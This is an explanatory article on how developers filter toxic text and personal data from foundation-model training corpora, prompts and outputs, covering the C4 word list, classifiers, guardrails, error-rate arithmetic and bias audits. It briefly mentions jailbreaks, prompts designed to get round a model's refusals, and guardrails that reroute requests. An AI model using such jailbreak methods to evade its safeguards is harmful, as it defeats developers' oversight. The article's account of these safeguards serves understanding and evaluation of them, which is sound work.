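# Filtering toxic content and personal data in the training data, prompts and outputs of foundation models

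## How text is filtered before training, at the prompt and at the output

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on a broad body of data and then adapts to many uses. The language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. Each first learned to predict words by training on a pretraining corpus, which contains trillions of words taken mostly from the web. The web includes slurs, threats and insults, as well as people's phone numbers, home addresses and medical histories. A model trained on such text can later produce it, sometimes word for word.

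Developers remove or alter text before training, and they check users' prompts and the model's answers. All of these filters miss some abuse and private details, and they also remove some harmless text. Stricter filters miss less but delete more news reports, medical advice and conversations between friends who use rough language.

### From web page to answer

Suppose a small-town newspaper publishes an article on its website about a council meeting. At the meeting, a resident shouted a racial slur at the woman who owns the town's only bakery, and the reporter quotes the slur. The reporter's email address and a dozen reader comments, two of them abusive, appear below the article.

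A crawler, a program that follows links and copies pages, picks up the report. It may belong to Common Crawl, a non-profit that keeps a large public archive of the web, or to the AI developer itself. The filter that needs the least computation runs at this point, checking only the web address against a list of excluded sites. In an outline of its privacy safeguards, OpenAI (2025) says it excludes sites that mainly aggregate personal data, along with known sources of spam and illegal material. A local newspaper is not on such a list, so the page passes the filter.

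Software then cleans the text by stripping out menus and adverts, identifying the language and deleting duplicate copies. OpenAI also counts deduplication as a privacy measure, because a model is less likely to learn a private person's details from a page that occurs once than from one that occurs a hundred times.

Then the developer has to decide what to do about the slur, the comments and the email address, and there are several options:

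- Drop the whole page, and lose the report with the abuse.
- Drop only the offending sentences, which would remove the two comments but might also cut the quotation and leave the article hard to follow.
- Rewrite the abusive passages in neutral words.
- Mask the email address, meaning that a marker takes its place and the surrounding text stays.

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) describes another approach, in which Meta labeled toxic text in the training data for its Llama 3 models, left it in, and used the labels at a later stage of development.

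Pretraining uses the remaining text to set a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions. After that, no one can take a page out as a separate item. If the bakery owner objects a year later, the developer can delete the report from the corpus, but that doesn't change the trained model. The developer can still change the model's behaviour through post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions and refuse some requests. At this stage, OpenAI trains its models to reject requests for private or sensitive information, even when that information is available online, and to repeat less of their training data.

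A guardrail, a filter that runs while the model is in use, can check a prompt before the model processes it. Suppose a user pastes in a customer's complaint, complete with name, phone number and account number, and asks for an insulting reply. The guardrail can mask the numbers, block the prompt or send it to another model. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes a case of rerouting in which an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered queries on some topics in place of Fable 5. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and Anthropic acknowledged that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests. These safeguards targeted misuse in fields such as cybersecurity, not insults, but a filter for toxic prompts can work in the same way.

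If the prompt passes the input filter, the model may refuse on its own or write something firm but civil. A last filter can then score the answer and release it, mask part of it or replace it with a stock message. Developers also train on some of their users' conversations. OpenAI says it separates ChatGPT conversations from user accounts and filters out identifying information before training on them. Without that filtering, the customer's phone number could end up in the next model's training data.

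Where a developer places a filter affects how easily they can correct it. An output filter has to run on every answer, but an engineer can change its rules in an afternoon. Changing a pretraining filter requires training the model again, but the filter's effects stay in the model wherever it is run. By contrast, anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights are public, can run it without prompt or output filters.

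### What counts as toxic text and as personal data

Toxic text is text that is hateful, insulting, threatening or profane, as judged by a stated definition or a named classifier. The definition or classifier needs to be specified because the words alone do not determine whether text is toxic. A newspaper may quote a slur to report an offence, members of the targeted group may have reclaimed it as a greeting, and a bigot may use it to attack them. A filter that checks only for the slur itself has to treat all three uses alike.

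In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) tried to build this difference into their labels by sorting web pages into safe, topical and toxic. A topical page, such as a history of race riots, discusses something harmful, while a toxic page promotes it. They found that toxic pages make up 2.1–4.1% of web corpora and topical pages 3.4–10.6%, so a filter based on subject matter could easily delete more discussion of harm than promotion of it. Their toxic category is broader than the sense used above because it also includes health disinformation, guides to fraud and instructions for self-harm.

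People disagree about these labels too. Mendu and colleagues had two specialists, each with more than five years' experience of such material, label 491 pages independently. Their agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. That is good for this kind of work, but it limits what any filter can achieve, because when two experts disagree about a page, there is no correct answer for the software to match.

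European data-protection law defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Most software looks for a narrower category, personally identifiable information (PII), such as names, email addresses, phone numbers and account numbers. If a newspaper article mentions "the owner of the town's only bakery" and names the town, readers can identify her, even though the phrase contains nothing on that list. A PII detector would miss the phrase but mask the reporter's email address, which the paper publishes so that readers will write in.

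Masking every name would damage the training data, because text about history and science depends on names. OpenAI describes its own masking tool as able to distinguish a famous scientist's biography from a private individual's contact details. This requires judging context, which is much harder to automate than finding an email address by its @ sign.

### Four kinds of detector

The oldest detector is the blocklist, a fixed list of words, names or web addresses. It is fast, and anyone can inspect it, but it often flags harmless text because it matches terms regardless of context. Mendu and colleagues point out that the word "self-harm" can cause an article on suicide prevention to be flagged. The best-known example of this problem is the word list used to filter C4, a web corpus that Google researchers built.

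Pattern matching finds strings by their format rather than by checking them against a blocklist of particular words. A rule such as "some characters, an @ sign, more characters, a dot, a short ending" will find nearly every ordinary email address, including those not on any list. The method also suits phone and card numbers. It is nearly useless for insults, and it cannot distinguish a ten-digit phone number from a ten-digit part number.

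A trained classifier is a model, usually a small one, that has learned from labelled examples to give each text a score, for example between 0 and 1. It can detect hostile phrasing that contains no blocklisted words, but its scores also reflect its labellers' beliefs. It can also process only a limited amount of text at once. HarmFormer, trained by Mendu and colleagues, takes at most 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), so it may miss abusive comments at the end of a long article unless someone feeds it the page in pieces.

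The newest approach uses a large language model as a judge. The developer writes the definition in plain language, adds a few worked examples and asks the model to judge each page. This is the most flexible of the four detectors. It can follow an instruction such as "do not flag news reports that quote hateful statements", but not reliably.

These methods differ more in cost than in accuracy. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the text in that model's training data at more than ten trillion tokens. Ten trillion tokens of English is roughly 40 terabytes. A single processor core that checks 100 megabytes a second against a blocklist would take about 110 hours, which costs almost nothing, and matching simple patterns costs little more. A classifier the size of HarmFormer, with 149 million parameters, needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter per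 token, or 3 × 10²¹ in total. That would take one modern AI chip some 2,000 hours under good conditions and cost thousands of dollars, perhaps tens of thousands.

Using a language model as the judge is far more expensive. Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens for Claude Fable 5 at its launch. At that price, ten trillion tokens of input would cost $100 million, not counting the model's output, and a model at a fiftieth of the price would still cost $2 million. Both figures are too low for a ten-trillion-token training corpus, because the filter has to run over the raw crawl, which is several times larger than the filtered corpus.

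To avoid the expense of running a large model on every page, developers usually have it label a sample, then train a smaller classifier on those labels to process the bulk of the text. Mendu and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o label three million pages, selected about 258,000 of them so that harmful categories were well represented, and trained a classifier called HarmFormer on the result. Expense is less of a problem when filtering prompts and outputs, because a guardrail processes one conversation at a time, but even a fraction of a second of processing delays the user.

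### Precision, recall and the rarity of toxic pages

Recall, precision and the false-positive rate measure how well a filter works. Recall is the share of all toxic pages that the filter flags. Precision is the share of flagged pages that are toxic. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless pages that the filter flags. A classifier produces only a score, so the developer has to choose the threshold score above which the filter acts. Lowering the threshold flags more toxic pages but also more harmless ones.

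Most of the pages a toxicity filter flags can be non-toxic, even if the filter rarely makes mistakes on non-toxic pages. Suppose 1% of a corpus of one billion pages, or 10 million, are toxic, and the filter has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%. It would flag 9 million toxic pages and 19.8 million non-toxic ones, so about 69% of the flagged pages would be false positives.

| | Toxic pages | Harmless pages |
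|---|---|---|
| In the corpus | 10 million | 990 million |
| Flagged | 9 million | 19.8 million |
| Left in | 1 million | 970.2 million |

The filter flags 28.8 million pages, of which 9 million are toxic, so its precision is about 31% and more than two-thirds of the pages it deletes are harmless. Precision is low because the base rate of toxic pages is low. There are so many more harmless pages than toxic ones that the 2% of harmless pages wrongly flagged outnumber the 90% of toxic pages caught. If *p* is the share of toxic pages, *r* is recall and *f* is the false-positive rate, precision equals *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

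Suppose the developer raises the threshold, and recall falls to 70% while the false-positive rate falls to 0.2%. The filter now removes 7 million toxic pages and about 2 million harmless ones, so precision rises to 78%. But 3 million toxic pages stay in the corpus, up from 1 million. Every threshold involves this trade-off, and a sensible choice depends on the stage of filtering. A corpus of a billion pages can lose 20 million random pages without much harm, but a false positive at the prompt blocks someone's reasonable request.

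Real detectors often do worse than the one in the example. Mendu and colleagues tested several on their 491 labelled pages. The Perspective API, a widely used toxicity-scoring service from Google, reached a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.51. The researchers split each page into 500-character pieces, used the highest score among them and set the threshold at 0.4. Some of the misses are unsurprising because the test included kinds of harm that Google had not trained the service to detect. GPT-4o, with a prompt the team had carefully tuned, did better, with a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.79. For hate and violence alone, its precision fell to 0.73 and its recall to 0.61. The researchers attribute this drop to pages that merely report a hateful incident, like the article about the council meeting.

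With the same prompt, recall fell to 0.55 on Google's Gemini 2 Flash, 0.23 on the smaller Gemma 2, and 0.03 on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1. A judge's measured accuracy therefore applies only to one model with one prompt, and a developer who switches to a cheaper model has to measure it again. HarmFormer's scores of 0.88 and 0.81 also need caution, because the test labels came from its teacher model, GPT-4o. The scores measure how closely HarmFormer matches GPT-4o, including GPT-4o's errors on news reports.

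Precision scores from test sets also overstate how precise a filter would be on web pages, because test sets contain a much higher share of toxic text. OpenAI published a test set in which 522 of 1,680 texts (31%) are toxic. Mendu and colleagues measured a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.55 for the Perspective API on it, which implies a false-positive rate of about 5.4%. In a corpus where 3% of pages are toxic, the same error rates would give a precision of roughly 0.24. The true figure is probably higher, since ordinary web pages are easier to recognise as non-toxic than the borderline texts in a test set.

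Filters also remove mentions of some groups more often than others. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven filters over samples of Common Crawl and counted how many mentions of known people each one removed. A fastText classifier, a small and very fast type of model used in building the open Dolma corpus, removed 0.9% of the mentions of Western women and 0.3% of those of Western men. With profanity-check, another common tool, the figures were 0.89% and 0.21%. The Perspective API was nearly even, at 0.13% and 0.11%. The gaps need not all be mistakes, because some of the deleted sentences may have been abuse aimed at women, but they still reduce women's share of the corpus.

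### What developers disclose

Outsiders cannot easily establish whether any of this applies to a particular commercial model. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on English-language models, mainly from the upper ranks of six leaderboards, and found eight strategies for removing harmful text before training.

| Strategy | How it works | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative sources | Use only trusted collections, such as Wikipedia and books | BERT, RoBERTa |
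| Document seeding | Pick web pages by a rule of thumb, such as links that Reddit users upvoted | GPT-3, MPT-7B |
| Quality-based | Drop pages that look too unlike trusted text | GPT-3, Gopher, GLaM |
| Toxicity classifier | Drop text that a classifier marks as toxic | Qwen, Gemma, OLMo |
| Rule-based | Drop text by word list or other simple rule | T5, Falcon, Gemma |
| URL blocklist | Drop everything from listed sites | Falcon |
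| Human in the loop | Have people choose sources or label examples | BLOOM, LaMDA, Phi-3.5 |
| Safety policy | Apply the developer's own policy | Gemini, Llama 3, EXAONE 3.5 |

Developers use authoritative sources, document seeding and quality filters in the hope that respectable pages are also inoffensive, without checking for toxic text directly. These methods can affect who appears in a corpus far more than toxicity filters do. In the same experiment, a quality filter modelled on Wikipedia removed between 11% and 17% of the mentions of people, depending on the group, and one modelled on pages popular with Reddit users removed between 33% and 45%. The quality filters removed a larger share of the mentions of men than of women.

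For ten models, including GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2, the researchers found no mention of any such strategy. They describe openness rising and then falling. The makers of early models such as BERT did not consider harmful text in the training data. Developers of a second generation published their filtering methods, and C4 came out in both filtered and unfiltered versions. Stranisci and Hardmeier credit this change to a 2021 critique of large language models by Emily Bender and colleagues, although C4 is older than the critique. Since then, most developers have not released their filtering scripts and results, with exceptions such as Dolma and RedPajama, and descriptions have shrunk to a sentence or two. Google's report on Gemma mentions "both heuristics and model-based classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality content". Its 2023 report on Gemini refers to filtering "based on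 our policies". The survey covers only harmful text, and its search terms included "toxic", "bias" and "hate" but nothing about privacy.

The system cards of 2026, the safety documents that companies publish with new models, continue the trend. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages. Its account of the training data refers to "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification", but doesn't state what the classifiers look for or mention toxic text or personal data. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz (2026) read the new card closely in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and found no meaningful differences in that part. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one sentence on the subject, which says that the data went through a processing pipeline, "including to reduce personal information",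 and doesn't mention toxic text. The same card reports at length on how the finished model handles harmful requests and how well it resists jailbreaks, prompts that users design to get round its refusals.

Developers have disclosed slightly more under the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content on a standard form. In its summary for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes its text as "curated and filtered for quality and safety" and repeats that it reduces personal information. It says its measures against illegal content "may include" keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching, which compares files with the digital fingerprints of known illegal material. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 answers the question about illegal content in one sentence, which lists "active filtering, scoring,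 moderation, and blocking". The summary does not mention removing personal data from the corpus.

The form has a heading for illegal content but none for lawful abuse, which includes most insults and nearly all profanity. It also has no heading for removing personal data, so OpenAI's remarks on that are voluntary. In these accounts of their training data, neither company says what it counts as unsafe or gives a threshold, an error rate or a count of deleted pages.

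## The C4 list of forbidden words and whose text it removes

In 2019, Colin Raffel and colleagues at Google wanted a large body of clean English text to study how language models learn. Common Crawl was releasing about 20 terabytes of extracted text a month, most of it menus, error messages, duplicates and gibberish. They filtered the text from April 2019 with a few simple rules, described in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019). They kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark. They dropped pages that had fewer than five sentences or contained the placeholder phrase "lorem ipsum" or a curly bracket, which is common in computer code but rare in prose. They also dropped every page that contained any word on a public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene or Otherwise Bad Words". They named the remaining 750 gigabytes or so of text the Colossal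 Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, and Google trained its T5 and Switch Transformer models on it.

C4's filter removed any page that contained even one listed word. If the slur in the council-meeting report is on the list, the filter would delete the whole article, including its account of what the council decided.

### A list made for a search box

The list comes from Shutterstock, a stock photography company, and went online in March 2012, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms. Shutterstock used it to keep certain words out of its search suggestions and recommendations. The company's test for a word was "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" Shutterstock's *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012) has versions in more than two dozen languages, including Klingon, and includes a note that the choice of words is subjective.

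That question suits a search box, because a user who wants the word can still type it in full, but it is a poor guide to choosing training text for a language model. Sightengine, a company that sells content moderation, counts only 403 entries in the English list, mainly about sex, with almost none about hate speech. C4 was therefore filtered mostly for sexual vocabulary, though the list includes a few slurs. According to the page for a successor, *List-of-Dirty-Naughty-Obscene-and-Otherwise-Bad-Words_V2*, nobody maintains the original any longer.

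Such a crude rule made sense for Raffel and colleagues, whose tasks included translation and summarising news. They grouped offensive language with placeholder text and source code as content "unlikely to be helpful for any of the tasks we consider". Deleting a page by mistake did almost no harm, because their standard training run used about 34 billion tokens, a fraction of the finished corpus. The rule also needed no labelled examples, and anyone could rerun it and get the same result.

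### What the rule took out of C4

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt C4 with and without the word list and compared the two versions. The other rules reduced the corpus from 1.1 billion English pages to 395 million, and the word list then reduced it to 365 million.

The list removed 30 million pages, or 7.6%, but it cut the number of tokens by 21%, from 198 billion to 156 billion. The deleted pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and the surviving ones about 430. Some of that gap may come from the kind of page that uses such words, but a long page also has more chances to contain one. Because a single listed word is enough to delete a page, the filter disproportionately removes long documents, which are often the ones a language model can learn most from.

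Dodge and colleagues sorted a random sample of 100,000 deleted pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Sixteen groups, holding 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine and health, or with law and politics. Most of the pages the list removed were therefore not pornographic, although most of its entries describe pornography. Pages outside the sexual groups may still be harmful, because the groups reflect topic and a page about politics can be vile.

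The researchers then searched for 22 kinds of identity term, covering gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, and measured how strongly each was associated with deletion. Words for sexual orientation, including "heterosexual", had the strongest association. When they read a sample of 50 deleted pages, 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating. With samples this small, the true shares could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower. Most of the pages mentioning either word were offensive or sexual, so most of these deletions were correct.

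Dodge and colleagues used a statistical model, built from 60 million tweets and US census data, to estimate which variety of English each page was closest to. The list had removed 42% of the pages in African American English, a dialect common among African Americans though not confined to them, and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English.

The 42% figure is partly circular. The dialect model classifies text by its vocabulary, and *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019), which used the same model, gives "ass" as an example of a word that marks African American English. "Ass" is also on the C4 list, so some pages will have counted as African American English because of the word that got them deleted. This raises the rate by an unknown amount.

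The list is also only a small part of why C4 has so little African American English. In the finished corpus, 0.07% of pages were classified as being in the dialect. The 42% loss implies that the share was about 0.11% before the word list was applied. Either the crawl contained very little of the dialect, or the earlier rules had already removed it, or a model trained on tweets fails to recognise it on web pages. Restoring every deleted page would still leave C4 overwhelmingly White-aligned. Dodge and colleagues nevertheless recommended against using blocklists on web data at all.

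### Seven filters on the same sentences

In their benchmark, Stranisci and Hardmeier compared the C4 list with six other filters. They drew five samples of about 103,000 English pages each from the August 2024 Common Crawl and used software to find people's names. They matched the names to Wikipedia titles and then to Wikidata, the structured database behind Wikipedia, which records gender, place of birth and occupation. Each sample had about 128,000 mentions of identifiable people. The researchers classified these people as Western or "post-colonial", a group that included minorities such as African Americans, and counted how many mentions each filter removed.

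| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Perspective API | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| fastText classifier | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| profanity-check | 0.89% | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.22% |
| Quality filter (Wikipedia) | 12.7% | 15.1% | 11.2% | 17.2% |
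| Quality filter (Reddit links) | 33.1% | 44.6% | 33.4% | 42.6% |

The C4 list removed mentions of Western women at nearly twice the rate for Western men. Applying the list to the average sample lowers women's share of all mentions only slightly, from 21.5% to 21.2%, because men start with almost four-fifths of the mentions and the list removes few sentences overall. C4's own rule would remove more, since it deleted whole pages and the benchmark deletes only sentences.

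The five most frequent matches for the C4 list were "dick", "sex", "porn", "ass" and "nude". The test sentences name people, so some of the 2.3% removed for men are presumably about men called Dick. Among Western women, the filters most often removed sentences about pornographic actors, which is not one of the common occupations in the unfiltered sample. So part of the gap between women and men comes from sentences that the list was meant to remove. Stranisci and Hardmeier accept that such removals may do no harm in themselves, but object that they still reduce the representation of particular groups of women.

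Other researchers' refined version of Hatebase, a list of hate-speech terms, matched very different sentences. The five terms it matched most often included "slave", "blacks" and, surprisingly, "married to", which is common in biographies.

Classifiers that could replace the lists disagree about what to delete. The fastText classifier flagged 2,649 sentences and profanity-check flagged 2,155, but profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that fastText did. The Perspective API flagged just 459, and profanity-check also flagged nearly all of those.

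Quality filters are no substitute for toxicity filters, because both kinds tested kept a larger share of the sentences flagged as toxic than of all sentences. The quality filter modelled on Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences and at least 90% of the flagged ones (Stranisci and Hardmeier give both 90.5% and 93.5%). The one modelled on Reddit links kept 55% of all sentences and 69.3% of the flagged ones.

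The benchmark covers only people well known enough to have a Wikipedia entry, and Wikipedia has more entries on men than women and on Westerners than other people. It cannot show how filtering affects text about people who have no entry, such as "my neighbour" or "a Guatemalan nurse".

### Filters before training, guardrails after it

A second study by Stranisci, with Pranav and other colleagues, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (June 2026), covers some of those sentences by searching for nationality words and gender terms as well as names. It audited four pretraining filters and three guardrails on 102,727 pages from the same crawl. The filters were the C4 list, Hatebase, the fastText classifier from the Dolma corpus, and HateBERT, a classifier trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. The guardrails were three language models that label a message safe or unsafe: Meta's Llama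 Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge, an academic model. Each guardrail received single sentences as though a user had typed them.

The researchers measured agreement between systems with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If *a* is the share of cases on which two systems agree and *c* is the share on which they would agree by chance, kappa is (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*). Two filters that each flag a random tenth of all sentences will agree on 82% of them, mostly sentences that neither flags. If two filters that flag at the same rate agree on 91%, kappa is 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5. As with Krippendorff's alpha, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

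Agreement was 0.60 between Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge, but only 0.30 and 0.34 between Llama Guard and those two. The C4 list, a 2012 word list that takes no account of context, agreed with both Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge at 0.50, more than Llama Guard did. This doesn't prove that the guardrails work by spotting words, because the sexual vocabulary on the list often occurs in the sexual content that the guardrails look for.

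The table shows the audit's main finding, how often mentions of transgender and cisgender people get flagged. Cisgender people are those whose gender matches the sex recorded at their birth.

| System | Cisgender mentions | Transgender mentions |
|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Hatebase word list | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| Dolma classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% |
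| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% |

The same four systems also flagged women more than men. The C4 list's rate was 47.3% for men and 61.4% for women, and Llama Guard's was 19.4% for men and 30.1% for women. But three of the four filters show no such gap for transgender people, and two of the three guardrails flagged mentions of non-binary people slightly less often than mentions of men. Stranisci and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that all the filters and guardrails over-flag marginalised groups.

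These rates are also many times higher than the 2% to 4% in the earlier benchmark because, according to the researchers, they come from 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged, rather than from ordinary web text. The 76.8% for the C4 list therefore means that this list, more than the other filters, brought the transgender mentions into the set. It doesn't measure how often sentences about transgender people get flagged in the first place. The guardrails' higher rates may result from the same selection, since a guardrail against sexual content will flag sentences that were selected by a list of sex words. Pornographic sites use some of these gender terms as category labels, and the audit does not report how many of the sentences come from such sites.

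If every sentence had triggered at least one of the four filters, the filters' rates for any group would add up to at least 100%, but for cisgender mentions they add up to 77%. Either the calculation included sentences from outside the flagged set or the thresholds changed between steps. The direction of the gaps may well be right, but I would not rely on their size.

The C4 list flagged 99.3% of sentences mentioning Central America, Qwen3Guard 98.7% and Llama Guard 95.9%. Llama Guard flagged only 26.2% of those mentioning other regions. Stranisci and colleagues don't say how many sentences mentioned Central America. They report only that each region they analysed had at least 50 and that the seventeen regions had 9,975 in total. But their table shows that Hatebase flagged 0.2% of the Central American sentences. That must be at least one sentence, so there were at least 400 in all, allowing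 for rounding.

The rates are based on more than a few dozen sentences, but those sentences may come from only a few pages. Ordinary writing about Panama or Guatemala would not have a sexual word in 99 sentences out of 100, but a batch of near-identical adult adverts would. The researchers calculated their error margins as if every sentence were independent, so the margins are far too narrow if hundreds of sentences came from the same handful of sites. Until someone counts the pages, the result is a reason to look at the data but poor evidence of how filters treat Central Americans.

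### What passed, and what two students would have kept

Stranisci and colleagues also ran the guardrails on 257,210 sentences from the same pages that no filter had flagged. Each guardrail classified between 3,921 and 10,800 of them as unsafe, or roughly 1.5% to 4%. Llama Guard flagged a third of its unsafe sentences for privacy and another third for intellectual property. None of the four filters targets either category, so a corpus that has passed a toxicity filter can still contain private details. MD-Judge also classified 2,948 sentences under "representation and toxicity", which three of the four filters do target.

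In the next part of the audit, two linguistics students read 500 sentences and decided whether they would remove each one from a training corpus. They would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged and 91.3% of the text that the guardrails flagged. If the guardrails flag too much, as these results suggest, it is hard to also use them as evidence of how much harmful text the filters missed.

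The researchers deliberately picked many sentences on which filters and guardrails disagreed, so the students' percentages are not error rates for the web either. Clear abuse, which both would catch, is scarcer in the sample than among flagged sentences generally, and that raises the share worth keeping. The two students agreed on 85% of the sentences, but because both chose to keep most of them, chance alone would have produced about 72% agreement, and their kappa was 0.46. Mendu and colleagues' two specialists, who saw whole pages, reached 0.77 on a similar measure. It is often unclear from a single sentence whether the writer is making a threat or quoting one.

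The researchers asked the readers to weigh the harm of keeping a text against the harm of losing it, so "keep" did not have to mean "harmless". One sentence they kept, which the Dolma classifier had flagged, explained how a doctor examines a wart. Probably few people would want that removed. Another was an advert for call girls in Hyderabad, which one student thought worth keeping because sex workers might otherwise feel unrepresented. Many developers would remove it without hesitation. The audit shows that careful readers would keep much of the text these systems flag, but a more reliable estimate of how much would need more readers, from more backgrounds, looking at whole pages.

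It would also need to distinguish the people who wrote the removed text from the people it mentions. Both of Stranisci's studies count mentions, and a sentence about a transgender woman may come from her, from a journalist or from someone who hates her. Only the dialect figures from Dodge and colleagues come close to measuring whose writing the filter removes.

### Lists against classifiers

Word lists still have defenders, partly for practical reasons. The blog post *Negative words can be harmful* calls them fundamentally problematic because toxicity depends on context, but it still recommends a better list because lists are convenient and easy to run over trillions of tokens. Lists are also easier to inspect than most other filters. Dodge and colleagues could work out what C4 had lost because the 403 entries were public and the rule was one line long, and being so easy to check is part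 of the reason the C4 list has a bad reputation. Nobody outside the big laboratories can do the same for the classifiers described in this year's system cards.

A blocklist can also be tested before it is used. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how writing about hostile AI affects the models trained on it, built one by hand with entries such as "Superintelligence" and "The Terminator". The aim was to catch all 230 relevant documents in a labelled collection of 529 while removing less than 10% of the training data. The final list also catches material on ecology, software and the military, which the study knowingly accepted. No such test was reported for the C4 list.

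Classifiers are the usual alternative to word lists because they can take context into account, but they learn from labels that can carry the same mistake. Sap and colleagues examined two widely used sets of tweets that paid annotators had labelled for offensiveness. In both, tweets in African American English were more likely to be labelled offensive or abusive. A classifier trained on the smaller set marked as offensive 46.3% of the African American English tweets that annotators had found inoffensive, compared with 9.0% for White-aligned English. The tweets in that set had been collected by searching for terms from Hatebase, so the classifier also depended on a word list. Google's Perspective API gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%.

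In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) found the same bias in classifiers trained on each of five datasets. Such errors can also affect the language model itself. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) used labelled comments to steer GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, away from toxic text. They then measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a passage. With one method, perplexity roughly doubled on harmless tweets in White-aligned English. It more than quadrupled on harmless tweets that mentioned the minorities the filter was supposed to protect, for instance with the words "gay" or "Muslim".

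Better labels and better training can both reduce dialect bias. When Sap and colleagues told annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, the average rating for "could be seen as offensive to anyone" fell from 0.55 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) trained a classifier to detect abuse while discouraging it from relying on signs of dialect. This substantially reduced false alarms on African American English, with little loss of accuracy.

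Those experiments are five years old or more, and the systems have changed. In October 2026 Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested a word list called HurtLex, a toxicity classifier and three recent guard models on two sorts of sentence. One sort was harmless but looked hateful, such as a reclaimed slur or a reply that quotes an insult in order to reject it. The other was hateful without using a single slur or swear word. The last column shows how well each system told the two apart, where 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect. These are the English results:

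| System | Harmless text flagged | Hidden hate missed | Telling them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| HurtLex word list | 52.7% | 60.7% | 0.43 |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8% | 42.1% | 0.52 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 41.3% | 15.0% | 0.73 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 26.2% | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion parameters | 60.7% | 0.7% | 0.87 |
| Individual human annotators | – | – | 0.99 |

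Two of the three researchers work for Tuteliq, a company that builds safety systems of this kind, and the guard models were designed for a different task, judging requests to a chatbot. Even so, the results support both the critics of lists and the critics of classifiers. The ordinary classifier was barely better than chance on these sentences, and the word list was slightly worse than chance. A longer list didn't help. When the researchers put common words back into HurtLex, it missed less hidden hate but flagged 70.2% of the harmless text. The large guard models are better at classifying sentences by what they do, at least in English. The larger Qwen3Guard scored 0.59 in Arabic and 0.54 in Hindi written with Latin letters, where it missed 77% of the hidden hate.

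## Experiments that trained models on more or less toxic text

The C4 audits counted what a filter deletes from a corpus. Measuring how the deletion affects a model requires training the same model several times on different versions of the text. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models for *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, some of them to study the age and sources of the text. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained twelve more for *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. Both groups found that a model trained on more toxic text writes more of it but also recognises it better. Li and colleagues also found that such a model can be easier to make polite afterwards.

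Both groups measured toxic output with the Perspective API, so their results are only as good as its scores.

### What a Perspective score means

Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, released the Perspective API in 2017 to help news sites and forums moderate readers' comments. The API takes a short text and returns a score between 0 and 1. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" one that is likely to make someone leave the discussion. The API also scores insults, threats, profanity and other attributes separately, but researchers mostly use the general toxicity score.

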